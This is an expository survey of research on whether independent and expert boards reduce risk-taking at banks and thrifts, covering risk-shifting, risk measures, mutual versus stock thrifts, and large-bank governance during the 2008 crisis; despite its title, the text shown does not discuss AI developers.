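# Do Independent and Expert Boards Reduce Corporate Risk-Taking? The Evidence and What It Implies for AI Developers

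## What boards do, what counts as risk, and who bears it

A board of directors oversees a company's managers, usually on behalf of the shareholders who elect it. Regulators, stock exchanges and reformers commonly expect a board to restrain dangerous risk-taking better if more of its members are independent of the managers and more of them understand the business. That expectation guided much of the banking reform after the 2008 financial crisis, and people who hope better boards would make developers of advanced AI safer also rely on it. Most of the research concerns banks, whose failures are well documented and expensive for people who are not shareholders.

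### The work of a board

Under the OECD's 2023 principles of corporate governance, directors choose the chief executive and, if necessary, replace them. They review strategy, budgets and large acquisitions, monitor managers' performance, and decide how much risk the company will accept in pursuit of its goals. They also advise managers. In some countries, executives and outsiders sit on one board. In others, including Germany, a supervisory board without executives appoints and oversees a management board that runs the company.

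What directors do in practice is harder to establish. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, report questionnaires in which three-quarters of directors, few of them American, described their job as setting strategy and overall direction. Only 45% mentioned overseeing top management, and 23% mentioned being a watchdog for shareholders. Adams and colleagues also doubt that a board can directly detect wrongdoing by managers, since it depends on auditors, regulators and sometimes the press. Whatever their qualifications, outside directors see less of the company than the managers they oversee.

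The New York Stock Exchange's rules show what independence usually means. The NYSE's *Listed Company Manual* (2026) requires most companies to have a majority of independent directors, and a director qualifies only if the board finds that he or she has no material relationship with the company. The rules automatically disqualify anyone who, for example, has worked for the company in the last three years or received more than $120,000 from it, excluding directors' fees, in any twelve months of that period. A large shareholding alone does not disqualify a director, because the exchange is concerned with independence from management. Some countries also want directors who are independent of a controlling shareholder. Researchers usually measure board independence as the share of directors who are not managers and have no material ties to the company, though some count every non-executive director.

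Under the OECD principles, directors must act in the best interests of the company and its shareholders, while they "take account of" creditors, workers and affected communities. A director's mandate, meaning the interests that appointment, pay and legal duty bind the director to serve, therefore leans towards the shareholders as a body, even when the director owes the managers nothing. Conventional governance indices reward independence and responsiveness to shareholders, so a high score indicates a shareholder-friendly board.

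Financial expertise is distinct from independence, and directors often have one without the other. *Boards of Banks* (Ferreira, Kirchmaier and colleagues, 2025) studied banks in 90 countries between 2000 and 2020 and found directors who were highly independent but had little banking experience. Definitions of expertise also vary. *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2010) counts anyone who works or has worked in a financial institution or in a finance role elsewhere, including finance professors. Other researchers count years spent in banking and reach different results.

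### Two predictions about better boards

Managers may take foolish risks out of vanity, ignorance or greed for this year's bonus. Independent directors can refuse because they owe the managers nothing, and expertise in the business tells them when they should. After 2008 many reformers blamed the crisis partly on directors who had not understood what their banks were buying. Supervisors still put much weight on independence. But in the speech *Overseeing banks' governance*, Restoy (2026), who chairs an institute that advises bank supervisors, concedes that the evidence does not show that independent boards make bank failure less likely. Restoy finds better support for expertise, but as a help to banks' performance rather than their safety.

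Independent and expert boards could also increase risk-taking. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, while a chief executive has one job and one reputation, so the chief executive may be more cautious than shareholders would like. A board that serves shareholders faithfully will then ask for more risk. Expertise could have the same effect. Minton and colleagues point out that directors who understand finance will also understand how much of a bank's losses the government is likely to absorb. If independent directors side with depositors and regulators instead, they should reduce risk. The effect depends on whom the directors serve and whether managers were already taking more or less risk than shareholders wanted.

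### Managers, shareholders, creditors and everyone else

Becht, Bolton and Roell (2026), in *Bank Governance*, distinguish three conflicts of interest. The most familiar is between managers and shareholders. Managers who own little of the company may waste its money, protect their jobs or avoid profitable risks. Most of the usual remedies (independent directors, pay in shares, shareholder votes on pay) are meant to make managers act in shareholders' interests.

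Shareholders and creditors conflict because shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only what they invested. Becht and colleagues give the example of a bank that has assets of 30 and owes 30, which leaves its shareholders with nothing to lose. The bank spends 10 on a project with a 10% chance of returning 80 and a 90% chance of returning nothing.

If the project succeeds, the bank has 100, made up of its remaining 20 in assets and the project's 80. It repays its debts of 30 and the shareholders keep 70. If the project fails, the creditors get the remaining 20, which is 10 less than they are owed. On average, the shareholders gain 7 (a tenth of 70) and the creditors lose 9 (nine-tenths of 10). The project costs 10 and returns 8 on average, for an expected loss of 2, but a manager who works for the shareholders will still go ahead. Economists use the term risk-shifting for taking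 gambles whose gains go to shareholders and whose losses fall partly on creditors or taxpayers.

When debts of *D* fall due and the assets are worth *A*, shareholders receive *A* − *D* if that is positive and zero otherwise. This is the payoff of a call option, a right to buy the assets for the price *D*. Wider swings in *A* make the option more valuable, because shareholders keep any value above *D* but don't bear the shortfall below it. They have less reason to gamble when they have put in more of their own money. If the same bank had held assets of 40 against debts of 30, the gamble would have reduced the shareholders' stake from 10 to an expected 8, and they would have refused it. With these numbers, they gamble only if their stake is below about 7.8.

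Ordinary lenders would charge for the danger or withdraw their money as the bank weakened. Deposit insurance removes that check, since insured depositors get their money back either way and the expected loss of 9 moves to the insurer. Minton and colleagues describe the guarantee as a second option that shareholders hold, a put that covers the shortfall *D* − *A* when the assets fall below the debts. Large lenders who expect the government to rescue a big bank also have less reason to charge for risk or withdraw. The bank can then keep borrowing cheaply and has a reason to borrow more.

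Researchers disagree about how often banks act on the incentive to shift risk. Becht and colleagues cite the mortgage lender New Century, which moved heavily into riskier interest-only loans after rising interest rates hurt its portfolio in 2004. In the same year, it raised the share of earnings it paid out from 5% to 90%. But Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019), in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, followed thousands of US commercial banks through two periods that included banking crises and found little sign of such gambling on average. In the year after they fell into distress, banks on average cut lending growth and dividends, raised new capital and reduced their measured risk. Ben-David and colleagues suggest restraints such as managers' caution, the threat of a run, the value of staying in business, and regulators. Becht and colleagues reply to similar evidence from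 Italy that a bank can lower its overall risk while still moving towards gambles that favour its shareholders. That is possible, but it fits poorly with the finding that distressed banks raised new capital. The incentive seems real but often weaker than the forces against it. A board focused on shareholders' interests might try to reduce managers' caution, which is one of those forces.

A project can benefit a company's shareholders and creditors but still harm society. Suppose it is worth 3 to the two groups together, after every loss they bear themselves, but has a 10% chance of a failure that costs outsiders 50. The outsiders' expected loss is 5, so society is worse off by 2, but nobody who has a contract with the company has a reason to object. External harm is loss that a company causes to people who have no contract with it and does not pay for. In banking, the external harms are bailouts,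 recessions and failures at other banks. *Incentives matter* (Buch, 2025), a lecture by the European Central Bank's chief supervisor, puts the average fiscal cost of supporting banks in a crisis at 6–7% of national income in advanced economies. Public debt rises by about 20% of national income within a few years.

Reducing the conflict between managers and shareholders can worsen the conflicts that shareholders have with creditors and with outsiders. Suppose the bank with assets of 30 has a salaried chief executive who has a 90% chance of losing the job if the project goes ahead. The chief executive turns the project down, the creditors get their 30, and no value is lost. If an independent board loyal to the shareholders then replaces the chief executive, or pays the next one in shares, the bank takes the gamble. Its governance has improved by the usual standards, but the creditors lose an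 expected 9, and everyone else bears whatever the failure costs them. Becht and colleagues argue that the reforms after 2008 made this mistake on a large scale, and that paying managers in shares they cannot sell for five years does not correct it, because those shares also gain from volatility. The objection is much weaker for a company with little debt and no power to harm outsiders, because its shareholders bear the losses from their own mistakes.

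### How researchers measure risk

Researchers use the word "risk" for several quantities, and a board may raise one while it lowers another.

Share-price volatility is the simplest measure of risk. Minton and colleagues calculate it as the standard deviation of a bank's daily share returns over a year. It counts good surprises as well as bad ones, and it can be low while danger is building. The average for their US institutions was 1.6% in 2003–2006, when banks were taking on heavy exposure to property, and 3.6% in 2007–2008, when the losses arrived.

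Expected default frequency combines share prices with debts to estimate the chance that a company will default, usually within a year. Moody's starts by measuring how many standard deviations the market value of the company's assets lies above a default point, which is roughly its short-term debt plus half its long-term debt. Models of this kind have a known flaw when applied to banks, whose main assets are loans. A loan can never pay back more than the borrower owes, so its value barely moves in good times and swings sharply in bad ones. In *Bank Risk Dynamics and Distance to Default*, Nagel and Purnanandam (2019) show that a standard model put the average bank's chance of default over five years at about 5% in 2006. Their own model, which accounts for the limit on loan repayments, put it three times as high.

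Tail risk is the size of losses in the worst few per cent of outcomes, for example the average return on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) uses it as the main risk measure for US banks. It comes closer to what a regulator fears, but it can miss risk in a calm year, which has no very bad days. Share prices also leave out losses that someone else will pay. *Size Anomalies in U.S. Bank Stock Returns* argues that the government absorbs part of the tail risk of banks that investors consider too big to fail, so their shares look safer than those of a smaller bank with identical assets.

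Tier 1 capital is the highest-quality funds a bank has to absorb losses, chiefly shareholders' equity. Analysts usually state it as a percentage of the bank's assets, weighted by their assumed riskiness. The ratio measures the bank's capacity to absorb losses but gives little information about how much risk the bank is taking, and it is only as good as the weights. Meiselman, Nagel and Purnanandam found that high profits on shareholders' equity before a crisis predicted a bank's tail risk in the crisis much better than measures based on risk-weighted assets did. Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023 even though, as Buch notes, it met its formal capital requirements.

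Many studies of the 2008 crisis instead use the losses banks suffered during it, measured by write-downs or the fall in a bank's share price. These losses actually occurred, but they reflect luck as well as risk, since a reckless bank may escape them and a careful one may be hit by something nobody foresaw. A fall in share price measures neither prior risk nor harm to others, and it can even accompany a reduction in risk. When the Italian bank UniCredit announced in January 2012 that it would raise €7.5 billion in new capital, its share price fell by 45% within days. Becht and colleagues calculate that existing shareholders lost about 28% once the value of their rights to buy new shares is included, yet the new capital made the bank's creditors safer. Shareholders also cannot lose more than their investment, so the share price of a failed bank is the same whether its failure cost the public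 nothing or a hundred billion.

### Separating a board's effect from the company's choice

Even with a perfect measure of risk, researchers would struggle to isolate a board's effect, because companies choose their directors. A bank that plans to trade complicated securities will look for directors who understand them, so a researcher who later finds experts at risky banks cannot tell whether the experts caused the risk. Adams and colleagues illustrate this selection problem with two companies, one with a large board and weak results, the other with a small board and strong results. Each may already have the board that suits its circumstances. If so, the weaker company would do worse with fewer directors, even though comparing the two companies makes smaller boards look better.

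Researchers can try to address this problem with an instrumental variable, a source of variation in boards that affects risk only through the board. The number of retired bankers living near a company's headquarters might serve, if it makes expert directors easier to recruit and has no other connection with the company's risks. The method depends on both conditions, and the data can never fully confirm the second. For example, a town with many retired bankers may also have an unusual economy, which could affect the company's risks directly.

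Another method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in companies affected by a rule with the change in unaffected companies. If risk rises by 2 points in the affected group and by 5 in the other, the estimated effect is a reduction of 3 points. The method assumes that risk in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Fulvia Fringuellotti and Thomas Kroen, cited by Becht and colleagues, applied it to the limits that US regulators placed on large banks' payouts to shareholders in 2020. The banks' shares lost value and their debt gained, which is consistent with the limits having stopped a transfer of risk to creditors. The pattern reversed when regulators relaxed the limits. Researchers can make the same kind of comparison for boards when a law requires only some companies to add independent directors.

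## Savings institutions with and without shareholders

American savings institutions, known as thrifts, take deposits and lend mostly for housing. Some have shareholders, and others are mutuals, which formally belong to their depositors. Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger (2025) point out in *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust* that both kinds follow the same regulations and differ only in their governance and in mutuals' limited ability to raise outside capital. Comparing them is therefore a useful test of what happens when a board answers to shareholders.

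### Who controls a mutual

Depositors own a mutual mainly in name. At most savings and loan associations they may vote for the directors, but they usually ignore the ballot or sign their votes over to the managers. At many mutual savings banks they have no vote, and the trustees choose their own successors. Rasmusen (1988), in *Mutual Banks and Stock Banks*, cites the president of a San Diego association who admitted that nobody had come to an annual meeting in thirty years. In 1958, a member of another association asked for a membership list shortly before the annual meeting. The managers refused and returned his deposit, and he lost the court case that followed.

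Nobody can take over a mutual by buying up votes, and a mutual has no shares to reward its managers with. By the usual standards of corporate governance, its managers are badly overseen. Rasmusen argues that this weak oversight is why mutuals are safe. The managers have secure jobs, good salaries and various perks, but the law limits how much they can take out of the business. They have little reason to take risks, because they would earn little more in an excellent year and would lose their income if the mutual failed.

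In Rasmusen's numerical example, a bank has deposits of 20, no capital, and a manager who earns a wage of 1. It can choose a safe project that returns 24, a risky one that returns 16 or 34 with equal probability, or a bad one that returns 2 or 36 with equal probability. The average returns are 24, 25 and 19, so the bad project loses money on average. Suppose the bank has promised depositors 33 if things go well. After the wage and the depositors are paid, shareholders keep nothing from a successful risky project but 2 from a successful bad one, and they lose nothing if either fails, so they choose the bad project. The manager of a mutual, who gets the wage and perhaps another 0.5 in perks as long as the bank can pay, chooses the safe project.

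Along with this caution, Rasmusen expects mutuals to have higher costs and to keep incompetent managers in their jobs. In 2006 the mutuals that Balla and colleagues studied earned an average of 0.4% of their assets, while the stock thrifts earned 0.7%. The argument also assumes that nobody other than shareholders presses managers to lend. The Spanish savings banks had no shareholders, but their managers were still under pressure to lend.

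The research on thrifts compares forms of ownership and does not measure how many directors are independent. It is therefore more relevant to the board's mandate and the managers' rewards than to the board's composition.

### The savings and loan crisis

In 1980 the United States had nearly 4,000 thrifts, with four-fifths of their assets in mortgages. Interest rates then rose sharply, and the thrifts had to pay more for deposits while their existing mortgages earned the same as before. Sharma and Banerjee (2019), in *Risk-Shifting, Regulation, and Government Assistance*, describe how Congress responded by raising deposit insurance from $40,000 to $100,000 per account, relaxing capital requirements and letting thrifts make riskier loans, including loans for the full appraised value of a building project. The insurer could not afford to close the thrifts that were already insolvent, so owners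 with nothing left to lose could keep gambling with insured deposits for years. The thrifts it dealt with in 1988 had been insolvent for 42 months on average.

A mutual thrift has no separate shareholders with a claim to the profits, so nobody gains by making the depositors' money less safe. Esty (1997), in *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry*, therefore predicted that stock thrifts would take more risk, and found that their profits varied more than those of mutuals between 1982 and 1988. Thrifts that converted from mutual to stock form also put more money into risky assets, and their profits became more variable.

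A companion paper, *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (Esty, 1997), follows a mutual thrift and a stock thrift from 1983 to 1988. The two had been similar before 1983. The stock thrift adopted a riskier strategy, but only after it had converted from mutual form. It eventually failed, yet it still made large payments to its controlling shareholders. One pair of companies cannot establish a general rule, but the payments show how owners can profit from a thrift that fails.

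*The Determinants of Efficiency and Solvency in Savings and Loans* (Hermalin and Wallace, 1994) found that stock thrifts were less efficient than mutuals and more likely to fail. Among thrifts in the same lines of business, however, stock thrifts were more efficient and less likely to fail. Stock thrifts seem to have run any given business better but chosen riskier businesses. Hermalin and Wallace suggest that shareholders are good at controlling wasteful managers but bad for depositors' safety, as the theory of risk-shifting predicts. If ownership affects risk mainly through the choice of business, comparing thrifts within one line of business removes most of the effect.

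The end of the crisis provides another test, because in 1989 the government closed the thrifts' insurer, stopped giving financial assistance to failed thrifts and tightened the rules on capital and investments. Sharma and Banerjee found that stock thrifts then shifted toward securities more than mutuals did. Securities are safer than most loans. They estimate that without the changes, the stock thrifts in their analysis would have held $4.5 billion less in securities and lent $2.14 billion more. This suggests that the shareholders had been taking risks at the insurer's expense. The evidence doesn't fit that explanation perfectly, because stock thrifts also increased their construction and land loans relative to mutuals, and several rules changed at once.

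### The housing boom and bust

Balla and colleagues examined 1,160 thrifts that had less than $10 billion in assets at the end of 2006 and had existed for at least five years. They excluded thrifts that belonged to insurers, brokers and other companies outside the industry. Between 2007 and 2013, 17 of the 743 mutuals failed (2.3%), compared with 48 of the 417 stock thrifts (11.5%).

To see whether other differences explained the gap, they modelled each thrift's probability of failure using its condition at the end of 2006 and the severity of the slump in its home state, measured by the rise in unemployment and the fall in house prices. Low capital, low earnings and overdue loans all predicted failure, but mutuals remained less likely to fail even after accounting for these factors. With every characteristic at its average, the model gives a failure probability of about 2.5%. Turning all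 the mutuals into stock thrifts adds roughly 2 percentage points, and a large increase in construction lending (one standard deviation) adds about as much.

The result is weaker among the 735 thrifts overseen by the Office of Thrift Supervision, a former federal agency. In this group, 12.7% of stock thrifts and 2.9% of mutuals failed, but once the model accounts for their other characteristics, the remaining difference could be due to chance.

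Many of the stock thrifts under that agency had lent heavily to builders and developers. At the end of 2006, construction and land loans made up 9.8% of assets at the average stock thrift and 4.2% at the average mutual. These loans were the only type of lending that predicted failure. Home mortgages did not, even though the crisis began in housing. Balla and colleagues infer that small thrifts mostly avoided the worst mortgages but were exposed to the housing bust through developers.

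Construction loans exceeded a fifth of assets at 81 thrifts, 67 of which were stock thrifts. Of the 81, 18 stock thrifts and two mutuals failed. Among the remaining thrifts, about 8.6% of stock thrifts and 2.1% of mutuals failed, so heavy construction lending explains only part of the gap in failure rates.

The failure model holds construction lending constant, so it misses any effect that ownership had on the decision to make those loans. Balla and colleagues therefore also studied the boom. They took 1,344 thrifts that existed at the end of 2001, when construction lending was low, and measured how much risk the 1,123 survivors had added by the end of 2006, adjusting for size, initial capital, local house prices and supervisor.

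Mutuals increased the construction share of their assets by 1.8 percentage points less than stock thrifts did, a big difference when the average increase was 2.6 points. Their assets grew by 19 percentage points less over the five years. They were also less likely to use brokered deposits, which middlemen place with banks and which regulators have long associated with risk. The last measure was the Z-score:

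Z = (average earnings + capital) ÷ standard deviation of earnings

All three quantities are shares of assets. The score is how many standard deviations earnings would have to fall below their average to wipe out the thrift's capital, so a higher score means a safer thrift. Mutuals' scores were about 60% higher.

The difference in Z-scores may reflect which thrifts survived. More than a third of the stock thrifts disappeared before the end of 2006, nearly all through mergers, compared with 4% of the mutuals. If buyers preferred the safer stock thrifts, the survivors would be an unusually risky group. When Balla and colleagues corrected for this, the difference in Z-scores shrank and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The correction did not materially change the results for construction lending or growth. It assumes that a thrift's earnings, cash and lending in 2001 affected its survival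 but not its appetite for risk. That assumption may not hold, because only earnings predicted survival, and a thrift with poor earnings might well take more risk to improve them.

Mutuals' home loans also performed better in the bust. A mutual's peak rate of overdue home loans between 2007 and 2013 was about 15% lower than that of a thrift with shareholders, after adjusting for the local economy and construction lending. Mutuals were apparently cautious with more than one type of loan.

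### Did shareholders cause the difference?

Mutuals might be safer simply because they find it hard to raise money. Traditionally they could add capital only by retaining profits, so they held more of it (13.0% of assets in 2006, against 10.5% at stock thrifts) and grew more slowly. Balla and colleagues' failure model already adjusts for capital, and also adjusting for recent growth barely changed the estimated effect of being a mutual.

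Hybrid thrifts offer a better test. Since 1987 a mutual has been able to set up a holding company, owned by its depositors, and sell outside investors a minority of the shares in a subsidiary, while the holding company keeps control. The hybrid can raise capital, pay dividends to outsiders and reward its managers with shares, all of which should make it behave more like a stock thrift.

The hybrids became only partly like stock thrifts. The median hybrid grew by 21% between 2003 and 2006, close to the stock thrifts' 25% and far above the 8% for mutuals as a whole. But its construction and land loans were 3.2% of assets, much closer to the mutuals' 2.6% than the stock thrifts' 6.5%. One of the 67 hybrids failed, compared with about eight expected at the stock thrifts' failure rate. With depositors formally in control, access to capital and faster growth did not make these thrifts fail as often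 as stock thrifts. However, the managers who chose this structure may have been unusually cautious.

Selection is a more serious problem for the studies of conversion, because managers who want to take risks have a reason to convert. Simons, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, examined the New England thrifts that rushed to convert in the mid-1980s. By 1992, 11% of the region's stock thrifts had failed, compared with 4% of its mutuals. The larger savings banks that converted in 1986 and 1987 had more capital than comparable mutuals in 1988, with equity of 10.6% of assets compared with 8.7%. Yet by 1990 these converts were losing 2.1% of their loans a year, while the mutuals were losing 0.8%.

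These converts had held more commercial and construction loans than other mutuals even before they converted, and the gap then widened. Some of the difference therefore came from the kind of thrift that converted, and conversion probably added to it. The managers also had a personal motive, because on average they and the directors bought 20% of the shares in a conversion, usually below market value. Among 55 thrifts that converted in 1986, the average share price had risen 62% by March 1987.

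Schrand and Unal (1998), in *Hedging and Coordinated Risk Management*, found that 81 large thrifts that converted to shareholder ownership between 1984 and 1988 then reduced their exposure to changes in interest rates and slowly took on more credit risk, the risk that borrowers default. Before converting, they were about as exposed to interest rates as other mutuals, and that exposure had ruined many thrifts at the start of the decade. Schrand and Unal could not add the two risks together, so the effect on total risk is unclear. Conversion also brought new capital and new forms of pay at the same time, so it is hard to say which of them changed the managers' behaviour.

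*Financial Condition and Performance of Savings and Loans* (Jahera, Page and Hudson, 2006) examined 154 thrifts that converted to stock ownership in 1992 and 1993 and reported no significant changes due to conversion. The converts' holdings of bonds below investment grade rose by 0.59 percentage points over three years, but those of established stock thrifts rose by 0.62 points over the three years from 1992. This is only weak evidence against the risk-shifting account, because nearly all the converts were well capitalized beforehand and the industry had recovered under the stricter rules of 1989, so shareholders had less to gain from taking risks. The effect of shareholder control probably depends on how much of the loss shareholders can pass on to others.

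A thrift's risk-taking may also depend on how much pressure its shareholders can apply. For several years after a conversion, regulations stopped any investor from holding more than 10% of the thrift, which protected its managers from takeover. In *The effect of changes in ownership structure on performance*, Cole and Mehran studied 88 converted thrifts and found that their shares performed better once this protection expired. The improvement was greater where managers had increased their own stakes. Cole and Mehran acknowledge that the gains could have come from less waste or from riskier assets that shifted losses to creditors and the deposit insurer. Since shareholders could gain either way, the improvement doesn't show whether the thrifts became safer or riskier.

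Evidence from ordinary banks in the same housing boom suggests that the pressure matters. In *Bank Risk-Taking and the Real Economy*, Falato, Favara and Scharfstein found that publicly traded banks expanded mortgage lending and relaxed their standards much more than privately held banks, although both kinds had shareholders. They attribute the extra risk to institutional investors and pay in shares, which they say led the traded banks to give more weight to short-term share performance.

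## Shareholder-friendly boards at large banks before and during 2008

Researchers compare large banks by how closely their boards serve shareholders and how much power those shareholders have. After the crash, many officials assumed that better boards would have prevented some of the losses. In a 2008 report for the OECD, Grant Kirkpatrick attributed the crisis to an important extent to "failures and weaknesses in corporate governance arrangements". If managers had gambled against shareholders' interests, banks whose boards defended those interests should have lost less.

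*The credit crisis around the globe* (Beltratti and Stulz, 2012) found that large banks with more shareholder-friendly boards had significantly worse share returns between July 2007 and December 2008 than other large banks. These banks had been no less risky before the crisis, and they cut their lending more during it.

### Board scores and share returns

The study covered 164 banks in 32 countries, all with assets above $50 billion at the end of 2006. Todesco reports in *Good Governance Was Not a Blessing During the Credit Crisis* that their returns over the eighteen months averaged −51.8% and ranged from −99.5% to +29.1%.

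The board index uses data from Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. It credits a bank for each of 25 board features, which cover director independence, committee make-up, board size, transparency, and how the board conducts its work. A high score means the board follows the practices governance advisers recommend. The index does not measure how much risk the directors accept or how well they understand it.

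In *Why Did Some Banks Perform Better During the Credit Crisis?*, an early version of the study, Beltratti and Stulz (2009) estimated the relation for 98 banks in 20 countries. Among banks in the same country, each extra point on the index was associated with a return 5.0 percentage points lower. The estimate fell to 3.0 points when they controlled for banks' finances, national regulation and national institutions, but that calculation also compared banks across countries.

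The worst-performing quarter of these banks scored 13.8 on average and lost 87%, while the best quarter scored 10.8 and lost 17%. By the two estimates, the three-point difference in scores accounts for 9 to 15 points of the 71-point gap in returns, or between an eighth and a fifth. Similar indices for auditing, executive pay and openness to takeovers had no consistent relation to returns.

Beltratti and Stulz doubt that banks with shareholder-friendly boards did worse simply because those boards made managers admit losses sooner, which would lower the share price without any extra risk. They point to the month after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, when investors should have preferred banks that had already disclosed their losses. Banks with high board scores again did worse that month, after accounting for other differences. Among 41 banks with suitable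 figures, a higher board score also went with larger write-downs relative to assets. The sample is small, but write-downs are better evidence of bad investments than a falling share price.

The result also held for a larger sample of 387 banks with assets above $10 billion, according to *The Limits of Good Governance in the Great Recession* in strategy+business.

### Risks that investors rewarded in 2006

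In a passage quoted by strategy+business, Beltratti and Stulz suggest that these boards chose strategies they believed would maximize shareholders' wealth, "perhaps by taking advantage of implicit or explicit governmental guarantees". They do not conclude that the boards were careless. The strategies then exposed the banks to dangers that emerged in the crisis. *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis* cites the banks' earlier returns as support for this reading. The quarter of banks with the worst returns in the crisis had returned 38.7% in 2006, compared with 26.0% for the quarter that later did best.

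The reversal shows that investors had favoured the banks that later lost most. It is weaker evidence that shareholder-friendly boards chose those banks' strategies. If they had, controlling for each bank's 2006 return should have weakened the relation between board scores and losses. Instead, the 2009 estimate rose from 5.0 points to 5.4 after controlling for 2006 returns and balance sheets. But one year's return is a crude measure of the strategies investors liked, so the explanation could still be right.

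Measures of risk from before the crisis are hard to interpret. Stulz reports in *Why did some banks perform better during the credit crisis?* that banks with more shareholder-friendly boards had a lower distance to default (the basis of expected default frequency) in 2006, which made them riskier by that measure. But the banks that did better in the crisis also had a lower distance to default that year than the banks that did worse. Distance to default did not predict which banks would lose most, so it cannot explain why banks with shareholder-friendly boards did badly.

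Securities backed by subprime mortgages are a more specific possible explanation. According to strategy+business, banks with shareholder-friendly boards invested more aggressively in the highly rated ones, which looked safe in 2006. Yet Stulz, Isil Erel and Taylor Nadauld found that the average US bank held only 1.3% of its assets in highly rated slices of securitized debt, and the median bank held 0.2%. The large trading banks held about 5%. If a bank with equity equal to 6% of its assets lost a fifth of a 5% holding, it would lose a sixth of its equity. These securities could therefore seriously damage the large trading banks, but they explain little about a typical bank.

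Capital and funding explain more of the losses than governance does. In the 2009 estimates, a bank with a Tier 1 capital ratio 1.8 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher had a return 14.7 percentage points higher. Deposits made up 73% of assets at the best-performing quarter of banks and 53% at the worst-performing quarter. Depositors are less likely than money-market lenders to withdraw their funds in a panic.

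Beltratti and Stulz also calculated how much of the variation in returns each group of factors explained. A bank's country alone explained 19%. Adding the governance measures raised this to 29%, while adding balance sheets and 2006 returns instead raised it to 42%. Boards can influence capital and funding, so these figures do not measure everything boards contributed. They do suggest that balance sheets would have been more useful than board scores to a regulator trying to predict which banks would lose most.

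### Powerful owners and insulated managers

Laeven and Levine (2009) measured shareholders' power directly in *Bank governance, regulation and risk taking*. They compared banks across countries and found that banks took more risk where shareholders had more power relative to managers. Risk was generally higher at banks with a large controlling owner, though the difference was smaller in countries whose laws protected shareholders well. Stricter regulation was associated with lower risk at banks with dispersed shareholders but higher risk at banks with a large controlling owner.

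Beltratti and Stulz found no relation between having a controlling shareholder and a bank's returns during the crisis, even though a dominant owner can dismiss a cautious manager more easily than thousands of small shareholders, who find it hard to act together. Their measure may have been too coarse to detect a relation, because it counted only shareholders with more than 25%, and four-fifths of their banks had no such shareholder.

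If shareholders want risk because the government will bear part of the losses, their influence should increase risk most where a rescue is most likely. *Corporate Governance and Bank Insolvency Risk* (Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and colleagues, 2014) examined this for banks in 22 countries between 2004 and 2008. Its index combined the 25 board features with 19 others covering pay, auditing and takeovers. Banks with higher scores were closer to insolvency, as measured by the Z-score and the distance to default. They also had more bad loans, more volatile assets and less capital. The relation was stronger for large banks and for banks in countries with sound public finances, where the government could better afford a rescue.

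This evidence fits risk-shifting better than the crisis returns do, because it concerns the chance of insolvency and where the government's guarantee is worth most. To address the selection problem, Anginer and colleagues used the average governance score of a country's other banks as an instrumental variable, and the relation remained. But national conditions such as a property boom or pressure from foreign investors could affect both banks' governance and their risks, so this method only partly addresses the problem.

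*Corporate governance and bank capitalization strategies* (Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and colleagues, 2015), by the same researchers, found a less uniform pattern for capital and for separate features of governance. Banks with boards of nine to twelve members, the size the index treats as most effective, had less equity relative to total assets. Their regulatory capital ratios were no lower, which suggests that they borrowed more but held assets with low official risk weights. Banks with takeover defences had more capital, as one would expect if secure managers are cautious, but in the much smaller group of banks outside the United States, those with takeover defences had less.

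### Bailouts and managers who are hard to remove

A bailout is closer to the harm that worries the public than a falling share price is. In *Management insulation and bank failures*, Ferreira, Kershaw and colleagues (2021) studied how long a majority of shareholders would need to take control of the board at each of 276 US banks. They scored each bank from 1 to 6 based on its charter, its bylaws and state company law.

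About three-quarters of the banks had staggered boards, in which only a third of the directors stood for election each year. Shareholders would normally need two annual meetings to win a majority of the seats on such a board. At some banks they could do it faster, for instance by removing directors without giving a reason or by adding seats and filling them. Managers were well insulated at only about 38% of the banks, where shareholders had no such shortcut and would need about two years.

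The US Treasury put capital into 56% of the banks in the sample in 2008 and 2009. Banks whose managers had been well insulated from shareholders in 2003 were 19 percentage points less likely to receive it. The difference was 18 points after accounting for size and borrowing, and 22 points after also accounting for the state, the share of independent directors, their banking experience, ownership and pay. In a smaller group of 151 banks, it was 38 points. A staggered board on its own did not predict whether a bank received capital, which shows that a standard governance measure can fail to capture how much power shareholders have.

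Part of the difference arose because insulated banks more often turned down bailout money. Among banks whose applications the Treasury had approved, they were 28 percentage points more likely to do so. Ferreira and colleagues take this as a sign that these banks were stronger and had perhaps taken less risk. But insulation did not predict profits, market valuations or share returns, and a stronger bank should have done better on at least some of these.

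Another possible explanation is that managers disliked the pay limits attached to bailout money, and insulated managers found it easier to refuse. Ferreira and colleagues argue against a bad-governance explanation, partly because insulated banks were not clearly less likely to apply for the money. But a manager might have applied as a precaution, then refused once the terms or the bank's prospects became clearer. The study is good evidence that shareholders' power predicts bailouts, but weaker evidence that it made banks fragile.

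### Chief executives with more to lose

Pay in shares is another way to test whether aligning managers with shareholders adds risk. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, calculated how much the chief executives of 95 US banks would each gain if their bank's share price rose by 1%. The average gain was $1.1 million and the median $0.5 million. Banks whose chief executives had more at stake did worse. A gain nearly five times as large (one standard deviation) was associated with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower during the crisis and a return on equity 10.5 points lower in 2008.

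The evidence is less consistent than those figures suggest. The chief executive's percentage ownership of the bank was not significantly related to returns, nor were cash bonuses once the researchers accounted for other differences. Options did not appear to make returns worse. Pay can also make managers cautious. Anginer and colleagues found that banks held more capital if their chief executive's shares and options were worth more, but that US banks held less if their chief executive stood to gain more from volatility.

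At the median bank, the chief executive stood to lose shares and options worth about eight times a year's compensation. At the end of 2006, James Cayne's stake in Bear Stearns was worth $1,062 million, and Richard Fuld's stake in Lehman Brothers was worth $911.5 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no evidence that chief executives sold off their holdings before or during the crash, which suggests that most did not expect their banks to collapse.

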